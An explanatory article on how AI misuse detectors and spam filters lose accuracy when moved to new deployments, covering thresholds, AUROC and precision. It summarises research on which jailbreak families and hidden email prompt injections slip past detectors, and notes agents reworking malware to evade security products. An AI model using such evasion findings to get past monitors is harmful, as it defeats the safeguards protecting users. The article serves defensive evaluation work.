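# Do misuse detection rules carry over from one deployment to another?

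## What is a misuse detection rule, and what can change when it moves?

A misuse detection rule is anything that flags activity on a computer system as possibly harmful. Email providers use such rules against spam, banks use them against stolen cards, and companies that run AI systems use them against people who want help with fraud, malware or weapons. A good rule takes labelled cases and expert time to build, so its owner will usually want to reuse it in other deployments. A deployment is one product, customer base, language community or institution in which a rule runs. The source deployment is where somebody built the rule, and the target deployment is where somebody now wants it to work.

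### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a company tunes a cyber misuse detector on its consumer chatbot, then uses it unchanged on a coding product for security professionals. One of the first customers is a penetration tester, someone firms hire to break into their systems and report security flaws. The tester pastes in the code of a login page and types "find vulnerabilities in my code". OpenAI uses this request as an example of ambiguity, since the user could be planning to fix the flaws or to attack through them. A few turns later, the tester asks for a working exploit, code that uses a flaw to break in, to prove to the client that the flaw is real.

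The input is whatever the detector receives, which here is the conversation so far, including the pasted code. The detector converts the input into a score, which is higher for more suspicious items. AI products commonly use two kinds of detector. A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or reply breaks a safety policy. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations. These are numbers the model already computes as it processes the text, so running a probe takes little extra compute. Suppose the tester's conversation scores 0.81.

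An item is flagged if its score is at or above the threshold, so whether 0.81 matters depends on the threshold. The company set its threshold at 0.70 after looking at chatbot data and deciding which mistakes it most wanted to avoid. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) make such a choice explicit for Google's models. They pick the threshold with the lowest weighted error on labelled data set aside for the purpose, and they weight a false alarm on everyday traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless question about security. That seems reasonable for a general assistant, where few people ask about security. In the tester's product, harmless questions about security are the everyday traffic, so the same weights would give the least weight to the most common mistake.

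Once the score passes the threshold and the detector flags the conversation, what happens next varies by company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an immediate response for one of the company's Claude models: the classifier blocks the request, the user gets a notice, and a less capable model answers instead. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a slower layer on top of this kind of blocking. When suspicious activity passes a further set of thresholds, OpenAI may limit access while it reviews the activity, and customers can appeal. If a business customer has not given each of its users a separate identifier, the limit can apply to the whole organisation, so one tester's exploit request could contribute to locking out every colleague. According to an OpenAI help page, some account-level checks also cover both ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding product, and recent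 activity in one may affect requests in the other.

Serious cases also go to investigators. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, after a detection its investigators reconstruct what the person was doing, try to identify them, ban the accounts, and use the findings to improve the classifiers.

The flag on the tester is a mistake, and a better reading of the conversation might not have prevented it. Anthropic's published rules for cybersecurity requests list exploit development among the activities that can be judged legitimate or harmful only from context, such as who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The tester's authorisation is a contract with the client, which has no effect on the score unless someone supplies it to the detector or to a reviewer.

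### What can be moved

The company in this example moved a trained classifier and its threshold as a package. It could have moved less, or something else.

The simplest thing to move is a signature, a fixed pattern that a detector matches exactly or almost exactly, such as a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents), a network address or a string of text. Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), written for the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of known malware that arrives as an attachment named "freepics.exe". A signature for that name catches the file in any mailbox until the attacker renames it "freepics2.exe", and then misses it everywhere. Some security writers use "misuse detection" to mean signature matching alone. Scarfone and Mell avoid the term because other methods detect misuse too, and that wider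 sense is the one that fits AI products.

A hand-written behavioural rule describes a pattern of conduct instead of a fixed string. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques and ways to detect them. One entry, MITRE ATT&CK's *Brute Force Authentication Failures with Multi-Platform Log Correlation* (2025), covers password guessing, where many failed logins are followed by a successful one. The entry lists "mutable elements" that each user of the rule has to fill in, including the time window (5 to 10 minutes, for example), the accounts to watch, and the number of failures that should raise an alert (perhaps 10 to 15). This format is useful because it separates the part of the rule that should hold anywhere from the part that depends on how often a particular firm's staff mistype their passwords.

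A trained classifier can't be separated into parts this way. Its behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to labelled examples, and nobody can tell by reading the weights which ones reflect attacks in general and which reflect the habits of the chatbot's users. A probe is also tied to one particular model, because it reads that model's activations. It can move to a second product only if that product runs the same model; otherwise the company has to train a new probe.

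The threshold is a single number, so it is the easiest part to change and probably the easiest to forget. Recalibration means resetting the threshold, or the mapping from scores to probabilities, for the target deployment without retraining the detector.

A written policy can move to another deployment without any software. Anthropic's cybersecurity rules sort requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as exploit development, low-risk dual use such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign uses such as debugging and installing patches. Another firm could adopt these categories but build a quite different detector.

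Labelled examples are items marked as misuse or harmless. The most useful are often hard negatives, which are harmless items that closely resemble misuse, such as a student's question about how a famous break-in worked.

These parts depend on one another in a fixed order. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a revision in which the company first rewrote the classifier's rules to carve out harmless uses in more detail, then produced new training data from those rules, and then retrained the classifier on that data. A firm that takes over only the finished classifier therefore also adopts the source's definition of misuse, even if it has never read the policy. If it takes over the training examples instead, it can at least relabel them.

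### What can differ at the other end

Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data a detector was built on and the data it now meets. Drift is such a shift over time within one deployment. A move to a new deployment can bring a large shift in a single day, and it can do so in at least seven ways:

- Harmless traffic: chatbot users send recipes and homework, while users of the coding product send server logs, password-checking routines and scripts that scan networks.
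- The mix of misuse: a detector that learned mostly from novices asking how to get into someone's account may now meet practised criminals who request one unremarkable component of a malware program at a time.
- Prevalence, the share of all activity that is misuse: if the company vets its security customers, misuse might fall from one conversation in 1,000 to one in 50,000.
- The definition of misuse: under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approved security professionals get reduced blocking, so the same request can be a violation from one customer and a normal day's work from another.
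- The form and length of the input: a chat message may run to 40 words, whereas a coding tool may pass along a project's entire codebase with the harmful request in one line near the end.
- What the detector is allowed to see, and who looks at its flags: Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement in which automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and the flags go to the customer's own staff, with no review by Anthropic's employees required.
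- How offenders respond: Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, which the company links to Russian espionage, whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until they did not.

Statisticians summarize much of this list with three probabilities. If X is the input and Y is whether it is misuse or harmless, then P(X) describes how often each kind of input turns up, P(Y) gives the prevalence of misuse, and P(Y|X) is the chance that a given kind of input is misuse. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring automated risk decisions, treats a change in each as a separate type of drift because they differ in how easy they are to see. A change in P(X) is visible in the inputs. A change in P(Y) is only partly visible, and it undermines thresholds. A change in P(Y|X) can leave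 the inputs unchanged, so only checked outcomes reveal it. The tester's exploit request is an example of this last type, because the same words could appear on the chatbot and in the coding product but be much more likely to be harmless in the coding product.

Two items on the list fit the scheme badly. A limit on the data the detector may use changes X itself, because some of the information is no longer available to score. Offenders who adapt are reacting to the rule, so the shift they cause may begin only after the rule has started working in the new deployment.

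### Counting the mistakes

Measuring how well a detector works means comparing its flags with the truth. The standard layout for this is a confusion table, which has one row for each true state and one column for each decision. The counts below are invented and cover 10,100 conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

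The detection rate is the share of real misuse that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the miss rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are real misuse, here 80 of 180, or 44%. Reviewers see more false alarms than real cases, even though the detector flags only 1% of harmless conversations, because harmless conversations are a hundred times as common as misuse in this example. Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the detector, so it can fall sharply after a move even if the detection and false positive rates stay the same.

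All of these figures describe the detector at one threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless items. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen misuse item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose three misuse items score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless items score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The misuse item scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs of one misuse and one harmless item, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, it can stay high in a new deployment even when the old threshold flags far too much or far too little.

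In a running system, the "flagged" column of the table is easier to fill in than the other, because reviewers do it as part of their normal work. They can also use it to estimate the false positive rate fairly well. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so dividing the 100 false flags by all 10,100 conversations still gives about 1%. The detection rate is harder to estimate, because someone has to find the 20 missed conversations among the 9,920 unflagged ones, which reviewers had no reason to open.

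### Loud and silent failure

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) starts from the observation that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" when their inputs change. The program keeps producing scores without crashing or printing a warning. With a misuse detector, though, the people around the system will notice some errors much sooner than others.

In a loud failure, the rule flags too much. Reviewers fall behind, and paying customers run into blocks during legitimate work, which some of them appeal. A silent failure is missed misuse. A user who got an exploit will not complain, and the dashboard shows few flags, as it would if there were little misuse to find.

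The same installation can both raise false alarms and miss attacks. Scarfone and Mell warn that a new intrusion detection system will probably produce many false positives until its operators tune it, and that without considerable configuration, some systems may detect only a few older, easily identified attacks. The detector in the coding product could likewise flag penetration testers repeatedly while missing a harmful line in a large codebase.

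Hurriedly reducing false flags can make a rule miss more misuse without anyone noticing. Suppose the team in the table's invented example raises the threshold until false flags fall from 100 to 30, and correct flags also fall from 80 to 50. Precision rises from 44% to about 63%, complaints drop, and the reviewers catch up with their queue, but the number of misuse conversations missed rises from 20 to 50.

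## Why can a rule that still ranks well fail at its old threshold?

The company in the penetration tester's case took its threshold of 0.70 from chatbot data. That threshold can give wrong results in the coding product even if the detector still scores nearly every attack above nearly every piece of ordinary work.

A common way to choose a threshold looks only at harmless traffic. The company decides what share of harmless conversations it can afford to flag, say 1%, and scores a sample of harmless conversations from the source deployment. It then puts the threshold at the score that only the top 1% of the sample reach, which statisticians call the 0.99 quantile. In symbols,

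threshold = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in C}),

where C is the sample, s(x) is the score of conversation x, α is the false positive rate the company will accept, and Q₁₋α is the value that a share 1 − α of the scores fall below.

The formula has no term for misuse or the target deployment. A threshold copied to a new product may no longer flag 1% of harmless conversations, because that rate was measured on the original sample. The weighted-error method that Kramár and colleagues use for Gemini also takes labelled misuse into account, but it still depends on one particular dataset. AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

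### One detector in three deployments

Suppose the raw scores of harmless conversations follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and misuse scores follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. Raw scores can fall below 0 or above 1. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses the same textbook model to compare probes. In this model, how well the scores rank conversations depends only on the distance between the two means in standard deviations, which here is 3. The AUROC is the chance that a random misuse score is higher than a random harmless one. The difference between two such scores has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(3/√2), or about 0.98, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

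The 0.99 quantile of the harmless scores is 2.33. With the threshold there, the detector flags 1% of harmless conversations and 75% of misuse.

Suppose the detector is moved to a coding product where every conversation scores one point higher, perhaps because server logs and scripts share vocabulary with attacks. The harmless and misuse means both rise by 1, so the distance between them is still 3 and the AUROC stays at 0.98. But the old threshold is now only 1.33 above the harmless mean, so the detector flags about 9% of harmless conversations and 95% of misuse.

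In a third deployment, every conversation scores one point lower, perhaps because inputs are long and each suspicious line counts for less. The AUROC is again 0.98, but the false positive rate falls to about 0.04% and the detection rate falls to 37%. This shift has the same effect as accidentally raising the threshold by one point in the source deployment.

What reviewers see depends on precision:

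precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Here p is the prevalence of misuse, TPR is the true positive rate (the detection rate), and FPR is the false positive rate. The numerator is flagged misuse as a share of all traffic, and the denominator adds the flagged harmless conversations. The table below applies the formula to 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are misuse.

| | Source | All scores 1 higher | All scores 1 lower |
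|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 9% | 0.04% |
| Detection rate | 75% | 95% | 37% |
| Misuse flagged | 75 | 95 | 37 |
| Harmless flagged | about 990 | about 9,170 | about 43 |
| Precision | 7% | 1% | 46% |

In the last column's deployment, the detector misses 63 misuse conversations instead of 25. To a review team, though, this deployment looks like the best of the three, because the queue has shrunk from more than 1,000 flags to about 80 and nearly half of them are real. The deployment in the middle column would bring complaints within days, even though the detector misses the fewest misuse conversations there.

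This happens because the odds that a flag is real equal the odds of misuse in the traffic multiplied by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate (TPR/FPR). That ratio is about 75 in the source deployment, 10 when scores rise and 850 when they fall. In the far upper tail, harmless scores become rare much faster than misuse scores, so a stricter threshold makes a larger share of flags real, even though it misses most of the misuse.

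### The same shift in real detectors

A model update can change a probe's false positive rate at its old threshold while barely affecting how well the probe ranks prompts. A company may keep the old probe and threshold after an update, even though the activations the probe reads have changed. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then swapped in an updated model. Across 18 comparisons on 16 public updates, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. The AUROC, which measures ranking, never changed by more than 0.006.

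The false positive rate rose most when the base version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, was replaced by the version trained to follow instructions. It went from 1.01% to 15.12% and detection went from 40% to 79%, while the AUROC slipped from 0.917 to 0.911. The one large fall came with a later Mistral update, which cut the false positive rate to about an eighteenth of its old value and detection from 74% to 37%, while the AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973. These detection figures nearly match the last column of the invented table. Shire and Kim also applied a published test for outdated probes that uses only AUROC, and all 18 passed. We can't estimate how common silent failures are from one case in 18, and the models had at most 9 billion parameters.

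The spread of the scores can change as well as their mean. In the invented example, if the harmless mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.2, false positives rise from 1% to 2.6%. Shire and Kim found that the shift in the mean alone accounted for the new false positive rate, to within a factor of 1.5, in 73% of 63 comparisons. Adding the change in spread raised that share to 90%.

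Thresholds also fail when the model stays the same and only the prompts change. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which covers Anthropic's own safeguards, reports that the same classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so part of the gap came from the classifiers' weakness on difficult chemistry, which a new threshold wouldn't fix. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), a study of probes on models that take both images and text, found false positive rates as high as 79% against a target of 5% when thresholds set on one dataset were used on another. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), the best threshold for one classifier of malicious prompts ranged from 0.01 on some datasets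 to 0.73 on another, so a default of 0.5 would not suit all of them.

### When only prevalence changes

Even if every score stays the same, the share of flags that are real depends on how common misuse is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) takes the share of malicious queries in real chatbot use to be about 8%. At that prevalence, if the detector still flags 1% of harmless conversations and 75% of misuse, 87% of its flags are real. At 1 in 1,000, the figure is 7%, as before. At 1 in 50,000, which a product with vetted customers might plausibly reach, it is 0.15%, so reviewers would go through roughly 660 flags for each real case.

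When misuse is rare, a large share of flags can be false even if the false positive rate is low. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which covers a content platform, calculates that at 0.1% prevalence, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all positives false. A company that estimated misuse by counting flags would therefore report nearly twice the true amount. Precision can also be low despite a respectable AUROC. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector of hijacked AI agents with an AUROC of 0.88 has a precision of 7.6% when 2% of activity is an attack and 0.4% when 0.1% is.

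Resetting the threshold to the local 0.99 quantile doesn't correct for a change in prevalence, because the harmless scores haven't moved. The company could raise the threshold further, but the detector would then catch less misuse. In the invented example, keeping precision at 7% when misuse falls to 1 in 50,000 requires a threshold of about 3.9, where the detector catches only 18% of misuse.

Changes in precision are also hard to interpret because prevalence affects them. Precision would rise from 7% to 46% if all scores fell by a point, or if misuse became eleven times as common and the detector stayed the same. The number of flags distinguishes the two cases, since there would be about 80 per 100,000 conversations if scores fell and about 1,800 if misuse became more common.

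### Thresholds from tidy prompts, applied to real users

The most thorough test of threshold transfer for AI misuse detectors so far comes from Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*. They studied jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to do what its training tells it to refuse. Four of their detectors use the model's internals:

- MTK compares a prompt's internal representation, layer by layer, with stored examples of harmless and malicious prompts.
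- GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how the model's weights would change in response to the prompt.
- HiddenDetect looks for internal signs of refusal.
- The linear probe is an ordinary classifier trained on activations.

The fifth, a baseline, flags text with high perplexity, which means that a language model assigns it low probability. The team ran all five on four open chat models, against twelve families of jailbreak.

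They set each threshold for 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. MTK's threshold still gave a false positive rate close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts typed by real users. The table gives the false positive rates.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
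|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Nineteen of the 20 combinations in the table overshot the target, several by a factor of five. The exception, HiddenDetect on Mistral, flagged too little. Nineteen of 20 also overshot on WildChat, a second collection of real user prompts.

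In a calibration set of 200 prompts, only about ten determine where a 5% threshold goes. Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that chance alone could push the measured rate to about 9%. That could account for only three of the 19 overshoots: HiddenDetect on Llama-2 and Llama-3, and GradSafe on Llama-2. When they calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, it gave fewer false positives than it did with the Dolly threshold. The source of the prompts therefore mattered most.

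MTK and the linear probe had used other Dolly prompts as their examples of harmless text, so the Dolly prompts in the calibration set scored as unusually harmless and lowered the threshold. A developer who calibrates on a held-out slice of the training data makes the same mistake. This can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity baseline has no stored examples and also overshot on all four models. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but still not exactly.

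### What a new threshold restored

After the team recalibrated MTK on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, its false positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts fell back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Its average detection rate across the twelve families also fell, from 97% to 57% on Llama-2 and from 93% to 74% on Llama-3, because the earlier rates had depended on flagging up to a quarter of ordinary users.

The return to 5% is very weak evidence that the detector works. If a company sets a threshold at the 0.95 quantile of a random sample of local harmless prompts, about 5% of other harmless prompts from the same source will exceed it, even if the scores are random numbers. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) gives an example with probes moved between models. After local calibration, all of them flagged close to 5% of harmless prompts, but one kind of transferred probe caught 81% of unsafe prompts and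 another caught 51%.

An average detection rate can hide bigger gaps. The next table shows how often recalibrated MTK detected four of the twelve families. Its AUROC was at least 0.85 in all 16 combinations and above 0.9 in most.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (adds an attack string to the request) | 11% | 0.2% | 100% | 3% |
| Zulu (translates the request) | 3% | 75% | 69% | 11% |
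| AutoDAN (evolves a jailbreak template) | 94% | 96% | 11% | 74% |
| DrAttack (splits the request into parts) | 58% | 86% | 12% | 79% |

If every attack in a family scores above 94% of harmless prompts but below the top 5%, the AUROC for that family is 0.94, yet a threshold set for 5% false positives catches none of the attacks. SAA on Llama-2 comes close to this. Its AUROC was 0.942, which would give about 72% detection if attack and harmless scores followed bell curves of equal width, but actual detection was 11%. When the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection of SAA rose from 11% to 100%, because nearly all of the attacks had scored just under the threshold.

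Other detectors also had gaps. With the target still at 5%, in 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, the detector caught less than 20% of at least one sizeable attack family despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more for that family. With the target at 1%, no internal detector averaged more than 42% detection on any model. Some failures were ranking failures. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.09, so it scored these attacks as safer than nearly all harmless prompts. The crude perplexity baseline caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models but did poorly on most attacks written in fluent language.

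Giving the detector examples of an attack it misses can help it catch that attack, but sometimes it then catches fewer of the others. When the team replaced a quarter of MTK's malicious examples with SAA-like ones and reset the threshold, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 44% to 32% and average detection of the other families from 47% to about 10%.

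These four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and are old by late 2026 standards, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to a current commercial system. The attackers were also easy opponents, since they only reused published prompts and never adapted to the detector. The finding about false positives seems more reliable than the one about particular attack families, because it held for very different kinds of detector and for two sets of real users.

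### New templates in an email system

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tests a guardrail on newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. In the test, a chain of AI agents answers email. An attacker hides an instruction in an old message, and one agent's reply may pass it on to the next agent. The guardrail, a public classifier called DonkeyRail, flags a reply that shares too much text with the messages the agent has read.

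At its default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged 36% of Luna's legitimate replies and 51% of Sol's, largely because users had asked for quotations or for a reused template. Xiao therefore used 192 legitimate replies to set a stricter threshold for each model, allowing at most three false alerts. The new thresholds produced none on those replies. On 192 replies to new request templates, however, they produced 15 false alerts for Luna (7.8%) and 69 for Sol (35.9%). Of the 19 Luna replies that spread the attacker's instruction, DonkeyRail caught 11 at the default threshold but only one at the stricter threshold.

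The 192 replies that produced zero alerts came from only 24 templates. If replies to the same template tend to trigger alerts together, the effective sample is closer to 24, and zero alerts in 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. Bad luck in calibration could then explain Luna's 7.8%, but not Sol's 35.9%.

Xiao changed the request templates and the format of the old messages at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change made the threshold fail. In an earlier run with unchanged templates, the strict threshold gave no false alerts on new replies, but it also caught none of 13 successful attacks. DonkeyRail is also a poor example of a rule that still ranks well. Its AUROC was 0.998 on its developers' labels but only 0.64 when Xiao compared Luna's successful attacks with legitimate replies, so no threshold would have made it a good detector for this task.

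### When the ranking weakens too

A new deployment can have different misuse but the same harmless traffic. In the invented example, suppose the mean misuse score drops from 3 to 2 while harmless scores don't change. The false positive rate stays at exactly 1%, but detection falls from 75% to 37% and the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.92. Recalibrating on local harmless conversations gives the same threshold as before, so the company would conclude that the rule still works.

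*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) shows how much performance a detector can lose even with an ideal threshold. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model reads, to divert it from its task. Akinrele and Gowda trained several detectors on a mix of injections and jailbreaks, chose thresholds on similar data, and tested the detectors on three other collections without changing the thresholds. One detector, which uses the small language model RoBERTa, had an AUROC of 0.98 on familiar data and 0.87 on a collection of new harmful requests mixed with everyday instructions. Its accuracy at the unchanged threshold fell from 96% to 75%.

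Akinrele and Gowda also report detection at exactly 5% false positives, using each collection's own results to set the threshold. This is equivalent to resetting the threshold perfectly for each collection, but detection was still only 58% on the new collection, compared with 96% on familiar data. The 96% is rough because the familiar test set had only 40 harmless prompts, and 5% of that is two prompts.

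The best detector can also change with the threshold. On the new collection, a detector using another small language model, DeBERTa, did slightly better at the frozen threshold than RoBERTa combined with hand-written rules. But at 1% false positives, the DeBERTa detector caught 34% of attacks and the combination caught 46%, even though their AUROCs were similar (0.85 and 0.87).

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports a more extreme case, using three publicly available prompt-injection detectors. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts and kept it fixed as the attacks changed. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. All three missed most instructions that were buried in an email or table and changed what the model did without using harmful words, such as an order to answer in code. On average,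 they gave the attacks they missed a probability of about 1% or less of being attacks. Ordinary documents get similar scores, so a threshold low enough to catch these attacks would also flag a lot of ordinary email.

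## Did spam filters work in mailboxes they were not trained on?

Email providers faced this problem long before AI companies did. Each mailbox is a small deployment with its own legitimate email, and a provider with millions of customers can't build a filter for each one by hand. Bickel (2006) explains in *ECML-PKDD Discovery Challenge 2006* that customers could train their own filters by marking spam, but providers wanted to spare them the time and effort. The alternative was to train filters on public sources, such as newsgroup messages and email sent to spam traps, which are addresses hidden on web pages so that spammers' address-collecting programs find them but people don't.

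Bickel announced a contest, held with a European machine learning conference, to test how well spam filters worked in inboxes they were not trained on. In Task A, contestants received 4,000 labelled messages. According to Mojdeh (2012), *Personal Email Spam Filtering with Minimal User Interaction*, 2,000 were spam from blacklisted servers, 1,600 were harmless messages from a public collection, and 400 were newsletters. Contestants then scored every message in three other people's inboxes, each with 2,500 unlabelled messages. Task B provided only 100 labelled messages and had 15 inboxes of 400 messages each. In both tasks, the organisers supplied word counts instead of readable text and judged entries by AUROC.

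### An error rate of 1% that became 21%

In *A semi-supervised Spam mail detector*, Pfahringer describes trying two standard classifiers on the contest's practice data, which included one labeled inbox. A support vector machine separates spam from harmless mail with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Naive Bayes adds up the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently.

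Pfahringer first used cross-validation, which means training on most of the labelled messages, testing on the rest, and repeating with a different test set until every message has been tested. The second test used the separate inbox. The table gives the share of messages each classifier got wrong.

| | Cross-validation on 4,000 messages | Separate inbox of 2,500 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.95% | 20.56% |
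| Naive Bayes | 3.08% | 51.20% |

The second column should be compared with random guessing. Half the messages in each of the contest's datasets were spam, according to Junejo, Yousaf and Karim in *A Two-Pass Statistical Approach for Automatic Personalized Spam Filtering*, so guessing would get about 50% wrong. Naive Bayes made 1,280 mistakes, compared with about 1,250 expected from guessing, a difference that chance could easily explain. The support vector machine did much better than guessing, but it made 514 mistakes in this inbox, when a developer relying only on its cross-validation result would have expected about 24.

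These error rates could come from bad ranking or just from a wrong threshold. A filter that flags everything gets half of a balanced inbox wrong, however well it ranks messages. Mojdeh later ran a standard support vector machine on the three Task A test inboxes and measured AUROCs of 0.71, 0.77 and 0.90. The ranking had therefore weakened too, by very different amounts for different users, so a new threshold would have fixed only part of the problem.

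### Words that belong to one mailbox

Pfahringer's tentative explanation is that the training data contained more than 100,000 different words, and people use them differently in different mailboxes. With that many words, a classifier can find a set that separates spam from harmless mail almost perfectly in one collection but is useless in another.

The organisers had replaced the words with numbers, so nobody could look up which ones were to blame. An older public collection gives a good idea of the kind of word involved. Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues took the harmless messages in *SPAM E-mail Database* from filed work and personal email, and they note that the word "george" and the area code "650" are therefore signs of harmless mail. George Forman was one of the collection's four creators. A filter trained on this data would treat any mention of a George as a sign of harmless mail, which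 makes sense for Forman's colleagues but for very few other people.

A classifier can also learn to recognise where its examples came from. All the labelled spam in the contest came from blacklisted servers, and most of the harmless mail came from one public collection. The classifier would treat any word that was common in that collection as a sign of harmless mail, even if the word only reflected what the contributors liked to discuss.

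The filters in this contest had no information about a word beyond the messages it appeared in. A detector built on a modern language model starts with general information about language, so it can recognize an unfamiliar name as a name. This should reduce the accuracy lost on new data, but it doesn't eliminate the loss. Akinrele and Gowda's RoBERTa detector lost roughly 20 percentage points of accuracy on new prompts, about as much as Pfahringer's support vector machine lost in the separate inbox. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the newer detector clearly still depended on where its training data came from.

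### Learning from an inbox without labels

Contestants had the messages in the test inboxes but not their labels, and the best entries made use of those messages. Junejo and colleagues, who won Task A, used a simple two-pass method. They first counted how often each word appeared in labelled spam and in labelled harmless mail, and used the counts to label the user's inbox. Then they counted the words in that inbox, using the guessed labels, and used the new counts to label it again.

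Suppose the inbox belongs to a gas trader and the public mail never mentions pipelines. In the first pass, the word "pipeline" has no effect on how the filter labels a message. But if it often appears in messages that the filter labels harmless because of other words, such as "meeting" and "attached", it counts as evidence that a message is harmless in the second pass.

The second pass raised average accuracy from 85% to 96% with the best settings for each inbox. Junejo and colleagues chose those settings using the test labels, so the 96% overstates the method's accuracy. With settings chosen on the practice data, accuracy was still 93.5%.

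Pfahringer's entry dealt with the surplus of words more directly. For each message in the inbox, it trained a new classifier using only the words in that message, usually a few hundred. It then adjusted the labels so that similar messages tended to get the same label. This took about 90 minutes per inbox on an ordinary computer of the time.

Mojdeh reports an average AUROC of 0.951 for the Task A winner and 0.949 for Pfahringer's entry. The Task B winner reached 0.946, while standard methods that ignored the unlabelled mail scored about 0.85. The unlabelled mail therefore contained a lot of useful information.

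A filter that learns from its own guesses can also reinforce its mistakes. Junejo and Karim's follow-up, *Automatic Personalized Spam Filtering through Significant Word Modeling*, ran up to four passes over the 15 inboxes of Task B. The second pass improved results in 14 of them, and the average AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.94. In the remaining inbox, the AUROC fell with every pass, from 0.81 to 0.79, 0.74 and 0.70. Junejo and Karim suspect that this user's spam and harmless mail used words very differently from the training mail. Without labels, a provider would have had no direct way to tell that this user's filter was getting worse.

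### Correcting the training sample

Another approach keeps the public labels but changes how much weight each labelled message gets. For *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering based on Biased Samples*, Bickel and Scheffer worked with an industrial partner that handled several million accounts. They could not read or label any customer's mail for legal and privacy reasons, but a program could process it.

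Ideally, a labelled message would count in proportion to how much more common such mail is in the user's inbox than in the public archive. Nobody knows those frequencies, so Bickel and Scheffer trained a second classifier to tell archive messages from inbox messages. It ignores whether a message is spam and only estimates where the message came from. The weight of a labelled message x is then

weight(x) ∝ 1 / P(archive | x),

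where P(archive | x) is the estimated chance that a message like x came from the archive. If this is 0.9 for a newsletter and 0.3 for a note about a gas contract, the note counts three times as much when the spam filter is trained.

For a new account with few messages, this estimate is unreliable. Bickel and Scheffer therefore used the other users' estimates as a starting point, which statisticians call a common prior. The new user's estimate is a weighted average of the existing ones and the user's own, and users whose estimates fit the new inbox well get more weight. (The "Dirichlet" in the title refers to the statistical model behind this average.)

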